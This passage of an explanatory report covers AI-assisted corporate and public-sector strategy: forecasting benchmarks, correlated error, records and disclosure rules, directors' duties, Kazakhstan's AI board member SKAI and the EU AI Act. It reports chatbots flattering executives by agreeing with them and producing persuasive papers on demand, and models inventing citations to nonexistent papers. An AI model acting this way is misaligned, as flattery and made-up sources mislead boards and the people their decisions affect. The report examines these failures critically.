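These experiments give the model a goal and a reasonably honest account of the situation. Executives may give it neither, and chatbots tend to agree with their users because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement highly. If the manufacturer's chief executive tells a chatbot that she has decided to close the plant and wants a paper explaining why, she'll probably get a persuasive one. That is harmless if the directors know what she asked for, but if she presents the paper as an independent analysis, they will mistake her own opinion for independent support.

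Models don't always go along with what they are asked to do. At one of the banks in RehearsalBench, the finance team wanted payroll cut by 10%. Astra found that nearly 16,000 weekday calls between nine in the evening and midnight had reached a recorded announcement because nobody was on duty. It moved staff hours to the evenings and declined to promise the cut, because the bank had to maintain a minimum level of service. That is good advice, but Siddiqui and Perera chose the run as an illustration, so it may not be typical. The request also came from one department in a file of documents, which is easier to resist than a chief executive who keeps pressing the point in conversation.

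A model can also be too willing to recommend a change. At two of the 14 banks, no available plan reliably beat changing nothing, but no model explicitly recommended changing nothing at either. Gemini 3.8 Flash did submit plans that changed nothing in three of its four runs on those banks, but it did the same in most of its other runs, including at banks where a change would have helped. A model asked for a plan may produce one whether or not the organisation needs it. The manufacturer would do better to ask what would have to be true for keeping the plant open to be the right choice, and then check whether it is true.

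False confidence is a mismatch between how sure a forecast sounds and how often such forecasts come true. Forecasters can measure it by asking a model for ranges that should contain the answer about 80% of the time, then checking how often they do. In RehearsalBench, the leading forecasting models' ranges contained the answer 80–100% of the time, so they were if anything too wide. The ranges from Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash often contained it only 11–50% of the time. A board that received the forecast "orders will fall by 10 to 14%" from one of these weaker models could not tell from the sentence alone that the range was far too narrow.

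More research by the model usually helps, but it can also make a wrong answer more confident. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracks an AI agent's probabilities as it searches for information. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (counted as 1 or 0), so 0 is perfect and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. On one set of 229 questions, the agent's average score improved from 0.200 to 0.160 between its first and last estimates. But in one case, asked whether a price would reach $188 during a certain week, the agent found a daily high of $189.33 and gave a probability of 98%. It later discovered that the price had to reach $188 after the question was created. The figure it found was correct, but it had missed a condition in the question's rules. A strategic forecast can fail in the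 same way if a model correctly reports that a customer's orders rose by 12% but misses that the customer was stockpiling before switching suppliers.

AI sometimes cites evidence that doesn't exist. RAND's reviewers found citations of imaginary papers in the drafts of their AGI report. A language model generates likely text, so it can make up a plausible author, title and year as easily as it writes any other sentence. Readers can at least check for invented sources by searching for the paper.

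Genuine documents with inflated claims are harder to deal with. Every bank in RehearsalBench came with a supplier's note about how well its voice agent worked, and the models could request more figures from suppliers, which overstated the true effects by a factor of up to about six. Siddiqui and Perera suggest that this may explain why all the models expected too much of AI tools. They haven't tested this by removing the notes, and it doesn't explain well why the models also exaggerated a drawback of the voice agent. The danger is still realistic for companies, whose files are full of sales material and whose earlier plans may also have been optimistic.

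### Relying on the advice too much

These errors do damage only when somebody acts on them. People over-rely on AI when they follow advice that their own knowledge, or a reasonable check, should have led them to reject. Researchers can measure reliance by asking for a forecast before and after the advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) does this with a game in which people play a city manager and get advice from an AI or a human expert. Someone who starts with a forecast of 100, sees advice of 140 and ends on 130 has moved three-quarters of the way to the advice. Whether that is too far depends on how accurate the advice is. Most managers in the Kickstarter tournament should probably have moved nearly all the way to Gemini 2.5 Pro's forecasts.

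Some evidence suggests that AI can improve a group's judgement while people stay in charge. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026), groups forecast sports results with and without AI agents that contributed to the discussion. When predicting which team would win, groups with agents did significantly better than the betting odds implied they should. Their advantage over groups without agents, which matters more for deciding whether to use the agents, was borderline (p = 0.050). With or without AI, groups did worse than expected at predicting whether a total would be over or under a given number. These results suggest that the agents help people who already know something about the subject and may not help people who are largely guessing.

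If that is right, it is a problem for boards, because directors are most likely to consult AI about unfamiliar subjects, where they are least able to notice a mistake. They may also not notice when AI isn't helping. More than 80% of the people surveyed in the sports study agreed that the agents had made useful contributions and helped their group make better forecasts, but the measured improvement was much less clear. Company surveys that ask directors whether AI has made their boards more effective collect the same kind of impression.

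### Uniform advice and correlated error

Advice that looks reasonable to each company can still be a problem if every company gets the same advice. In early 2026, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina gave seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, a series of choices that companies often face, such as whether to favour long-term or short-term growth, or whether to use technology to replace workers or assist them. Fortune (2026) reports that they ran 15,000 simulations. According to Levina, the models almost uniformly chose the same fashionable strategies whatever the context, a tendency the researchers call "trendslop".

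The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* reports that adding detail about the company reduced the bias only modestly. It also passes on advice to ask the model for the strongest case for the unfashionable option, such as competing on price with a standard product, and to be suspicious when the model recommends mixing that option with the fashionable one.

If most companies neglect the long term, a model that always recommends thinking about the long term will often be right. The experiment can't show that the fashionable advice was bad, because the companies were invented and there are no outcomes to check. But it does undermine the idea that a model has studied the particular company and found the strategy that suits it.

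A different kind of experiment also found too little variety. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to play the finance chief of a particular company on a particular date and rate its optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100, then compared its answers with 6,075 real ones given between 2002 and 2025. Within a typical quarter, the simulated answers had about 75% of the spread of the real ones. The figure was 90% when the model had seen a person's earlier answers, but only 26% when the person was new to the survey. The study tested whether the model could reproduce executives' opinions, not whether those opinions were accurate. But a company that tests a plan on a panel of simulated rivals or customers will hear less disagreement than it would from real people, unless it knows a lot about the individuals, and may mistake the agreement for support.

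The danger is correlated error, where firms that rely on the same model make the same mistake. Suppose twelve manufacturers each have to decide whether to close a plant, and each follows an adviser who is wrong 20% of the time. If the advisers make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least six firms get it wrong is about 2%, and the chance that all twelve do is about one in 240 million. If all twelve firms ask the same model and get the same answer, the chance that they are all wrong is 20%. The average number of mistakes is 2.4 in both cases, but with a shared model they happen all at once, so a region could lose every plant in the same year.

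Real companies would fall somewhere between these extremes. They give the model different information, and a model's answers vary from run to run. Human advisers aren't independent either, because they read the same business press and large consultancies sell similar ideas to competing clients. Nobody has measured whether AI increases the overlap among companies making real decisions.

Asking a second model may be less of a safeguard than it seems. If three models are each wrong 20% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a board that follows the majority will be wrong about 10% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the board will still be wrong 20% of the time and will feel more certain. In RehearsalBench, models from all six developers overstated the same three effects, which suggests that switching developers wouldn't have corrected those errors. A call-centre manager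 who had tried a similar system would have given a better second opinion.

### What better models would change

Some of these failures should become less common. Models that can look up sources should invent fewer of them, though a real source may still not support the claim. The best forecasters in RehearsalBench judged their own uncertainty much better than the weakest did, and the strongest models in CEO Arena could beat a fixed set of rules that five others could not. A company can already avoid some bad advice by using a strong model and asking it the same question several times.

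How readily models will agree with their users is harder to predict. Developers can train models to object more often, but the executive still chooses the question and decides what to show the board. A more capable model could write a better case for a bad decision, and the directors might find it harder to see what was missing.

Greater accuracy may also lead people to check less. In a hypothetical example, a model gets 20 of 100 recommendations wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, so ten get through. A better model gets only 12 wrong, but the reviewers have come to trust it and catch just one, so eleven get through and the company is slightly worse off. A company therefore needs to know how well its reviewers catch errors as well as how accurate its model is. It could test the reviewers by occasionally putting a known mistake into a draft.

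However much models improve, the manufacturer can't observe what would have happened if it had kept the plant open. A far better system might predict that outcome more accurately, but the board would still have to trust the prediction based on the system's record in other cases. That record would be most useful for decisions companies make often, such as setting prices, and least useful for rare ones, such as closing a plant.

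Better models could make correlated error worse. If one model becomes clearly better than the rest, more companies have a reason to use it. Suppose the twelve manufacturers all switch to a model that is wrong only 10% of the time. Each firm has halved its own risk, so none has a reason to switch back. But the chance that at least half of them are wrong at once is now 10%, five times what it was when they used separate, less accurate advisers. This increases the risk to a supplier that sells to all twelve.

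## What oversight do governments and universities face that private planners do not?

Governments and universities face more oversight than private planners, but much of it doesn't apply to strategy. The biggest difference is that outsiders can often obtain a public body's records. Review before a plan takes effect is only slightly stronger in governments and universities, and a company may suffer more for a failed plan than a government department would.

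Suppose a US federal agency must decide whether to close a regional laboratory. Its planners, like the manufacturer's, use a chatbot to forecast demand, suggest options and draft the paper.

### Prior review

Government agencies face some outside review of their plans whether or not they use AI. As Ponnock notes, the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires major agencies to keep a strategic plan. The current version of the law also requires them to publish the plan, consult Congress while preparing it and seek the views of people it may affect. The manufacturer has no such general duty. But an agency's plan can be broad enough to promise "more efficient research sites" without mentioning the laboratory, and the law doesn't require the same consultation on the closure paper.

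The Act allows only federal employees to draft these plans, a restriction probably meant to limit the use of consultants. Ponnock wants to automate the drafting with as little human involvement as possible. It is unclear whether an employee who prompts a chatbot and edits the result has drafted the plan in the sense the law requires.

Federal agencies also face separate rules on AI itself, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' management, last issued in April 2025. The current rules, set out in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), require agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could have significant effects once in use. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* lists the safeguards, which include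 testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm and a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply them or stop using the system.

Agencies decide for themselves which uses are high-impact. Around the deadline, the Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which exempted them from the safeguards. A planner would probably use a similar general assistant to draft a closure paper. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard, and one waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

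Some agencies set stricter rules for themselves. The National Archives and Records Administration's compliance plan (NARA, 2025) requires a person to check everything the agency's approved AI assistant produces. That would cover a strategy draft, but the company in our example could adopt the same rule at any time.

Universities have long reviewed some research before it begins. In the United States, an institutional review board, a committee that protects research participants, must approve much federally funded research on people. Under the federal rules, a study generally involves human subjects if researchers interact with living people to gather information about them, or use identifiable private information. A board may therefore check how a professor obtains consent and protects confidentiality when she interviews the laboratory's staff about their experience of the closure, but it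 usually has nothing to review if she gives a model published budgets and asks which laboratory the agency should close.

Even when a board reviews a study, under federal rules it should not count the findings' possible long-range effects on public policy among the risks. A board could therefore protect the staff being interviewed from a careless researcher without considering that they might lose their jobs because of her paper.

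Peer review, in which other experts assess a manuscript before a journal publishes it, is more useful for checking strategic reasoning. Reviewers may notice a made-up source or a forecast with no basis. But they usually see only the finished paper, and neither a memo for a client nor a university's own strategy goes through a journal. If a university's leaders use a chatbot to decide whether to close the chemistry department, they answer to governors or trustees, and perhaps an academic senate, much as the manufacturer's managers answer to their board.

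### Disclosure

US agencies publish an annual inventory of how they use AI. According to FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*, the practice began with an executive order at the end of Trump's first term, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The consolidated list had roughly 700 uses in 2023 and 2,133 in 2024. *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (Smith, 2026) puts the 2025 total at 3,611.

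Part of that growth comes from changes in what agencies count. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, but it told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much and that it had started to include research and development (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The inventories also leave out the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, and uses that other agencies keep secret for national security, so they miss some of the most consequential planning in government.

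Ordinary planning with a chatbot may also be hard to find in the inventory. Smith reports that in 2025 OMB introduced a category for widely used commercial tools, so that agencies could concentrate on describing more specialised uses. A reader might learn that the agency has a chatbot, but probably not that its planners used it to consider closing the laboratory.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a template for describing a tool's purpose, its data and how people oversee it. Government policy, though not statute, requires central departments to publish a record if a tool deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect the public. A forecasting model built to choose which public sites to close might need a record, but an official's conversation with ChatGPT about one closure probably wouldn't, because the records describe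 tools rather than individual conversations.

Australia's Department of Finance has a rule better suited to planning. Its staff must disclose AI content that significantly influences decisions on policy, advice or operations, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*. They needn't disclose routine drafting or summarising that a staff member has reviewed and approved. The rule focuses on AI's influence, whichever product staff use, but it relies on them to recognise that influence. An official who edits an AI-written list of options may consider this routine drafting, even if the list determined which options the minister considered.

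Public bodies don't always follow their own disclosure rules. In Washington State, a reporter at the public radio station KNKX obtained thousands of pages of local officials' ChatGPT conversations. WVIA's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* (2026) reports that many of the documents officials had produced with AI lacked the label that state guidelines called for. The reporter could discover this only because the public had a right to see the chats.

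Academic rules on AI use depend more on the work than on the employer. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, tells authors to disclose their use of AI and does not accept AI as an author. Since 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has barred its grant reviewers from using generative AI to write critiques. In 2025 it added that it would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants' original ideas. A company scientist who submits to one of these journals or applies for an NIH grant has to follow the same rules as an academic, while a professor who writes a strategy memo for a company usually doesn't have to follow them.

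### Access to records

Freedom-of-information (FOI) laws let the public request recorded information from public bodies, subject to exemptions. The public has no comparable general right to a company's records, though courts and regulators can sometimes demand them.

A British case shows how the public can obtain a minister's chatbot records. In January 2025 someone asked the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for the entire ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, who had spoken publicly about using AI in his job. The department refused on 11 February, saying that separating his personal conversations from his official ones would exceed its limit of £600, equivalent to 24 hours of work (*Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025). It suggested asking for only the official prompts and responses, in plain text. It received a request in those words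 the same day and released the text on 11 March.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains the full exchange, so the story is genuine, but the contents are fairly mundane. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on, what digital inclusion meant, and how to explain antimatter and quantum physics. His one policy question was why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT gave ten reasons, including cost, skills shortages and a lack of government support, and suggested awareness campaigns, grants and training. Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) later said Kyle had used ChatGPT for policy advice, which is a fair description only of his question about AI adoption.

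The released text is only part of a planning record, because it does not show whether Kyle acted on the answer or asked officials to check it. Still, it is far more than the public could have requested from the manufacturer if its chief executive had asked ChatGPT the same question.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates FOI in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, states in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that the law covers both the prompts that staff write to AI tools for work and the answers they receive. If a tool stores past conversations that fall within a request, the public body must search it. The body can't withhold an answer, such as a forecast, merely because it was wrong.

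Exposure may also change behaviour. Tech.eu reports that Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used chatbots for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025, although both used AI privately. There is no evidence that the release of Kyle's chats put them off, but it gives cautious politicians a reason to leave the prompting to someone else. Their officials still use AI, and the law covers those conversations too. Handling requests is another burden, and the ICO warns in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) that a growing number of requests written with AI are straining public authorities.

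Access is less certain in the United States, partly because agencies don't have to keep everything. In August 2026, the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) explained which AI material counts as a federal record (Graham 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). Under NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, an AI answer is likely to count if an agency saves it in its own systems and uses it for official business. Research results that nobody uses probably don't count. Agencies can also destroy some intermediate records once they have produced the document those records fed into.

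Suppose the chatbot suggested sharing the laboratory building with a university, and the planner dropped the idea before showing it to anyone. The agency would probably be free to delete that exchange. An outsider who later obtained the closure paper would see the options the agency had considered, but would not learn that the chatbot had suggested sharing the building.

Even if an agency keeps a planner's conversation with an AI model, the public may not be able to get it. The federal Freedom of Information Act covers records that an agency created or obtained and still controls. National Law Review's *Are ChatGPT Records Subject to FOIA?* finds no federal appeals court decision that directly addresses ChatGPT histories. One appeals court held that automatically generated browser histories fell outside the Act, in a case where agencies had not used them and employees largely controlled whether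 to keep them. The case for access would be stronger if a planner deliberately asked a model to compare closure options and then used the answer.

Contractors create another gap. Under a Supreme Court ruling that National Law Review cites, an American agency generally doesn't have to obtain private material that it never acquired. If a consultancy drafts the agency's plan, the consultancy's prompts may therefore not have to be disclosed. The British law also covers information that someone else holds on a public authority's behalf, so it could cover a consultancy's prompts, depending on the arrangement.

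Exemptions for internal deliberation matter especially for strategy, because most of the interesting material predates the decision. In 2025 the Pennsylvania news organisation WITF asked more than two dozen state agencies for employees' ChatGPT logs. The governor's office called the logs personal working papers and internal deliberations, and WVIA reports that the state's open-records agency largely agreed in February 2026. A media lawyer told WVIA that a policy created with AI would still be public, and that every chat was presumed public unless an agency proved otherwise. When deliberations are exempt, the public can read the final plan but may not see the rejected scenarios, which would often reveal more about how AI shaped the plan.

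Open-meeting rules can add oversight when an agency seeks outside advice. If the agency set up a panel of outside experts to consider the laboratory's future, the Federal Advisory Committee Act would generally require it to announce the meetings, hold them in public and make the papers available, with exceptions such as closing a meeting to discuss classified information. The Act doesn't apply to a panel made up entirely of federal employees, and it generally doesn't cover a consultancy working under contract. Open-meeting rules also wouldn't cover advice from a chatbot that replaced the panel, because there would be no meeting.

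British universities are generally subject to FOI law, though a professor's chats for a private consulting job might not be covered. A tribunal case about the University of Newcastle upon Tyne requires an "appropriate connection" between information and the public authority said to hold it. The technology department relied on that case when it refused the first request for Kyle's chats. In the United States, state records laws usually cover public universities but not private ones, so a private university's strategy can be as hard to inspect as a think tank's.

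### Challenge

Staff at the federal laboratory could comment if the agency consulted on its strategic plan. If the site then closed, staff might be able to argue in court that the agency had broken the law or failed to give adequate reasons. The plan itself would be harder to challenge, because a general strategy usually doesn't decide anyone's legal rights, and judges don't replace a lawful strategy with one they prefer.

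The federal AI rules add less oversight than they appear to. Vought's memo governs agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights for the public. High-impact systems are supposed to have an appeal process, but when FedScoop checked the State Department's inventory in April 2026, it found no information about appeals for either of the two remaining high-impact uses. The laboratory's staff would be unlikely to get an appeal against a chatbot's forecast anyway, because their agency probably wouldn't have classified that use as high-impact.

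Other scholars can criticise published university research and sometimes repeat the analysis. Participants in a study can complain to the committee that approved it. People who would only be affected by the recommended policy have no special standing, much like people affected by a think tank's report. The manufacturer's workers may have rights under employment law or a union contract, but those rights depend on the closure, not on the use of AI.

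### Sanction

Federal agencies answer to inspectors general, Congress and ultimately voters, who can expose poor governance, though often slowly. The Small Business Administration listed no high-impact uses of AI in the inventory that FedScoop examined in April 2026. In September its inspector general said the agency needed better classifications, an AI governance board and a strategy for generative AI, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Such a report is a useful outside check, but it does not by itself penalise anyone.

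The main penalty in the OMB rules is that an agency must stop using a high-impact system if it can't control the risks. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued uses that didn't meet the requirements, and the Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or returned them to development. A few other agencies appeared to have missed the deadline, and several large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no updated inventory.

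Universities can punish research misconduct, which American federal policy defines as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Investigators can seize research records, and a case can end in a retraction, dismissal or a ban on federal funding. But the policy excludes honest error, and investigators must show that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. If a professor publishes an AI-invented citation that she never checked, the outcome may depend on whether her carelessness was reckless. Giving sincere but terrible advice about closing a laboratory is not misconduct.

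Private planners can face stronger sanctions than public ones, at least for mistakes that hurt their owners. If a company closes the wrong plant, it loses money, its shareholders can replace the board, and directors who neglected their legal duties may be sued. An agency may keep both its budget and its leaders after a mistake such as closing the wrong laboratory.

### How the gap varies

The public has much stronger rights to see records from governments and universities than from private planners, though exemptions and missing records weaken those rights. It also has moderately more opportunity to challenge government and university plans, mainly because agencies have to consult and courts can review some of their final decisions. Published inventories add less disclosure than they appear to, because they are unlikely to show that a chatbot helped with a particular strategy. Prior review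 of AI-assisted strategy differs little between the two groups, except where the law requires consultation or a study involves human subjects.

Companies do not clearly face weaker sanctions than public bodies, but think tanks and independent researchers do. They risk mainly their funding and reputation, though transparency ratings put some added pressure on think tanks. National security secrecy also narrows the oversight gap between public bodies and companies, because the public can see little more of a defence ministry's AI-assisted plans than of a company's. Legislators and inspectors with security clearance may still be able to examine the ministry's plans, which is oversight that most companies don't have.

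The table describes typical arrangements in the United States and the UK for AI-assisted strategy, and individual organisations may face more or less.

| Organisation | Prior review | Disclosure of AI use | Access to records | Challenge | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Consultation on some plans; safeguards for high-impact AI | Inventories or public records of tools, with large omissions | Public right, with exemptions | Consultation; courts for some final decisions | Auditors, legislators and voters |
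| Universities | Ethics review of research on people; peer review of papers | Journal and funder rules for research | Public right at most public universities; little at private US ones | Scholarly criticism; complaints by participants | Severe for research misconduct; weak for bad strategy |
| Listed companies | Board | Mainly what matters to investors | Courts and regulators; shareholders in some cases | Shareholders; workers where law or contract allows | Market losses, removal of directors, lawsuits |
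| Private companies | Owners or board | Rarely compulsory | Courts and regulators; owners | Owners; workers where law or contract allows | Financial losses, owners, lawsuits |
| Think tanks | Voluntary, or a funder's condition | Mostly voluntary | Funders by contract; courts in a dispute | Public criticism | Loss of funding or reputation |
| Independent researchers | Voluntary | Mostly voluntary | Clients by contract; courts in a dispute | Readers' criticism | Loss of readers or clients |

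## What does the law require of a company that plans with AI?

A company can usually plan with AI without telling outsiders or keeping a record of what the AI contributed. Company law imposes duties on the directors who approve the plan, but these mainly protect the company and its shareholders. AI law, securities law, banking rules and competition law each apply to some plans, but they seldom regulate strategy itself.

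### What directors owe the company

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Suppose the manufacturer is one of them, and its board is about to vote on the closure paper. The directors owe a duty of care, so they must inform themselves of the important facts reasonably available before they decide. They breach it only through gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for approving the sale of the company after a two-hour meeting. They had relied on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and hadn't asked how he arrived at the price. The court made this finding even though the price was well above the market value of the shares.

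The business judgment rule protects directors who inform themselves, act in good faith and have no personal stake in the outcome. Under the rule, judges presume that the board decided properly and don't replace its decision with their own. The manufacturer's directors could therefore close the wrong plant on a model's advice and owe no damages, provided they had examined the advice with reasonable care. Even careless directors rarely pay damages, because Delaware lets companies waive directors' liability for breaches of the duty of care, and most large companies do.

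Directors must also monitor the company. They must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to serious problems, and they must not ignore its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the court let a shareholder sue the directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people, because he had plausibly alleged that the board had no process for overseeing food safety.

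A law firm's article on Mondaq treats the oversight of AI as part of the duty of care, but Delaware's courts place the duty to monitor under the duty of loyalty. Companies can't waive the duty of loyalty in the way they can the duty of care, but shareholders have to show bad faith to prove a breach. The courts have also been reluctant to apply the duty to monitor to ordinary business risks, which probably include an over-optimistic demand forecast. Directors would be at greater risk of liability if they ignored repeated warnings that the company's AI was illegally choosing older employees for dismissal.

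UK law is stricter as written. The Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment and reasonable care, skill and diligence. A court asks what a reasonably diligent person in the same job would have done, and expects more of a director with special expertise. A former data scientist might be expected to spot a flaw in a forecast that her colleagues could be excused for missing. British companies can't waive directors' liability for negligence in advance. The Act has no business judgment rule, although judges rarely second-guess honest commercial decisions.

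British directors may delegate work but must keep supervising it. After a rogue trader brought down Barings Bank in 1995, a court disqualified several of its former directors for failing to supervise him. A board that let an AI agent move orders between plants would presumably have to supervise the agent too, or make sure someone else did.

### When directors can rely on someone else

Directors can't check everything themselves, so Delaware law protects them when they rely in good faith on the company's records, its officers and employees, board committees, or outside advisers. For an outside adviser, the directors must also reasonably believe that the subject is within the adviser's competence, and the company must have chosen the adviser with reasonable care.

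The Mondaq article concludes that a board has to rely on the people who use the AI and check its work, not on the AI itself. A chatbot that advises a director on whether to close a plant isn't an officer, an employee or a committee. It also can't be an outside expert, however accurate its forecasts are, because it isn't a person.

The director could try two other arguments, but both look weak, though a court might disagree. She might say that she relied on the company that developed the chatbot, since "person" can include a firm, which is why boards can rely on investment banks. But nobody at the developer studied the plant or gave an opinion on it. She might instead say that the saved forecast was one of the company's records. But "records" describes accounts better than predictions, and she would struggle to show good faith if she knew that nobody had checked the figures.

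Directors are in a stronger legal position if the finance chief asks a chatbot for a forecast, checks it against the order book, tests its assumptions and presents the result as her own. They are then relying on an officer, and the law can protect them even if the forecast turns out to be wrong. It wouldn't protect them if they knew she had pasted in the chatbot's answer without reading it.

But the directors may not know that she used AI. Because the protection depends on what they reasonably believed, their ignorance might help them. The Mondaq article advises boards to learn how AI contributed to the information they receive, including its assumptions and limits. A planning record would be a sensible way to do that, but Delaware law doesn't require one.

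Directors without this protection aren't automatically liable. A board that used a chatbot alongside staff analysis and outside advice might still have informed itself well enough to satisfy the duty of care. The best-known Delaware case about a chatbot's strategic advice, which involved the game company Krafton, was decided on contract grounds and didn't settle that question.

### Who can enforce the duties

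In Delaware, shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if directors breach their duties. The manufacturer's workers, its suppliers and the town around the plant can't, unless they own shares. British law requires directors to consider employees and the community as they promote the company's success, but they owe this duty to the company. If the minutes show that the board considered the employees before it closed the plant, a challenge under company law is unlikely to succeed.

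Some American companies register as public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. This duty gives directors more freedom to keep a struggling plant open, but it doesn't let workers sue if the directors close it, because Delaware law reserves such claims for shareholders with a large enough stake.

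### SKAI's seat on the board

On 26 September 2025 the government of Kazakhstan went beyond using AI to advise directors and elected an AI system called SKAI to the board of its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna. The government is the fund's only shareholder, and the fund owns much of the country's oil, mining, energy and transport industry. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as an independent member with voting rights that analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008.

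SKAI's independence is doubtful. BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) reports that it runs on the fund's servers and uses a Kazakh language model owned by the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence. The government therefore owns the fund, chose SKAI as a director and owns the model SKAI runs on. The fund's head of digitalisation told reporters that SKAI gives an opinion on each item and votes accordingly. It had voted in favour of nearly everything, as had the other members, so its votes are no evidence that it changed a decision.

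Kazakh company law allows only natural persons, meaning human beings, to sit on a board. Samruk-Kazyna told an association of minority shareholders that a special law on the fund lets its sole shareholder, the government, elect the board. Ospanov (2025) finds this unpersuasive in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*. The special law covers who elects the directors but not who is eligible, and general company law applies wherever the special law has no rule. If the power to elect directors overrode the limit on eligibility, the government might also be able to appoint a company to the board, which Kazakh law doesn't otherwise allow.

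The country's financial regulator took the same view of the natural-person rule, telling the shareholders' association that it is mandatory for every joint-stock company, whoever owns it. In its reply, quoted in ТАСС's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*, the regulator added that an independent director must have professional judgement and bear personal responsibility.

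Directors may not delegate their functions, and Ospanov asks who would sign SKAI's ballot when the board votes without meeting. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, 16 of the board's 21 meetings in 2025 used absentee voting, and SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after its election. Only five meetings that year took place in person, so at least one of SKAI's six must have used absentee voting. If an employee filled in SKAI's ballot, a court might treat that as delegation.

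It is hard to see who would bring the case. Under the provisions Ospanov describes, a director can challenge a board decision only if they missed the meeting or voted against it. A shareholder can do so only if the decision harmed them or the company, and the only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI. Investors who buy the fund's bonds or enter joint ventures with it could still suffer if a court cancelled a decision, so Ospanov suggests they ask for written assurances of compensation.

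SKAI kept its seat after the regulator's reply, but later documents describe it more modestly. In 2026 the fund's railway company, Kazakhstan Temir Zholy, filed a draft prospectus in Hong Kong. Its section on the fund, HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, calls SKAI an additional board member "on a pilot basis" and lists it separately from the four independent directors. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* also counts SKAI among the board's eight members but not among the four independent directors. A stock-exchange notice, KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), includes SKAI in its total of "eight people".

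Delaware also requires every director to be a natural person. British companies need at least one human director, and an AI can't fill another seat because it has no legal personality. A company can still include an AI in board meetings without giving it a vote. Ospanov cites International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi, which created an observer's post for an AI that follows discussions and offers analysis.

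The dispute over the seat may distract from larger changes below the board. Nurlan Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive, said that AI would take part in 70% of management decisions within two years (Profit.kz, *Қазақстанда ЖИ-шешімдерді өндірістік процестерге белсенді енгізуде*). The natural-person rule doesn't stop managers from adopting whatever a model recommends. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that the fund has a new head and that the president wants major reform, so it is uncertain whether the fund will keep to Zhakupov's plan.

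### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies both to developers of AI systems, which it calls providers, and to organisations that use the systems in their work, which it calls deployers. It can also apply to an American manufacturer if people use the system's output in the EU. The Act bans a few uses of AI, and its main duties for deployers apply to "high-risk" uses. These include safety components of certain products and uses on a list that covers areas such as employment, credit, education and policing. Strategic planning isn't on the list, and a plan doesn't become high-risk merely because it affects thousands of people.

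The duties for listed uses don't start until 2 December 2027 because a 2026 amendment postponed them, as National Law Review reported that July. From then on, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell employees before it uses a high-risk system at their workplace, and tell individuals when such a system helps to make decisions about them.

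The table shows how these duties would apply to three common kinds of plan, depending on what the company asks the AI to do. It is one reading of the Act's text, since courts have not yet had a case in which to apply the duties.

| Plan | AI use probably outside the high-risk list | AI use probably on it |
|---|---|---|
| Market entry | Forecasting demand in Poland and recommending a launch date | None, unless the plan includes a listed task such as screening job applicants |
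| Redundancies | Forecasting orders and recommending which plant to close | Ranking individual employees for dismissal |
| Credit strategy | Recommending that a bank lend less to restaurant companies | Scoring the creditworthiness of individual borrowers |

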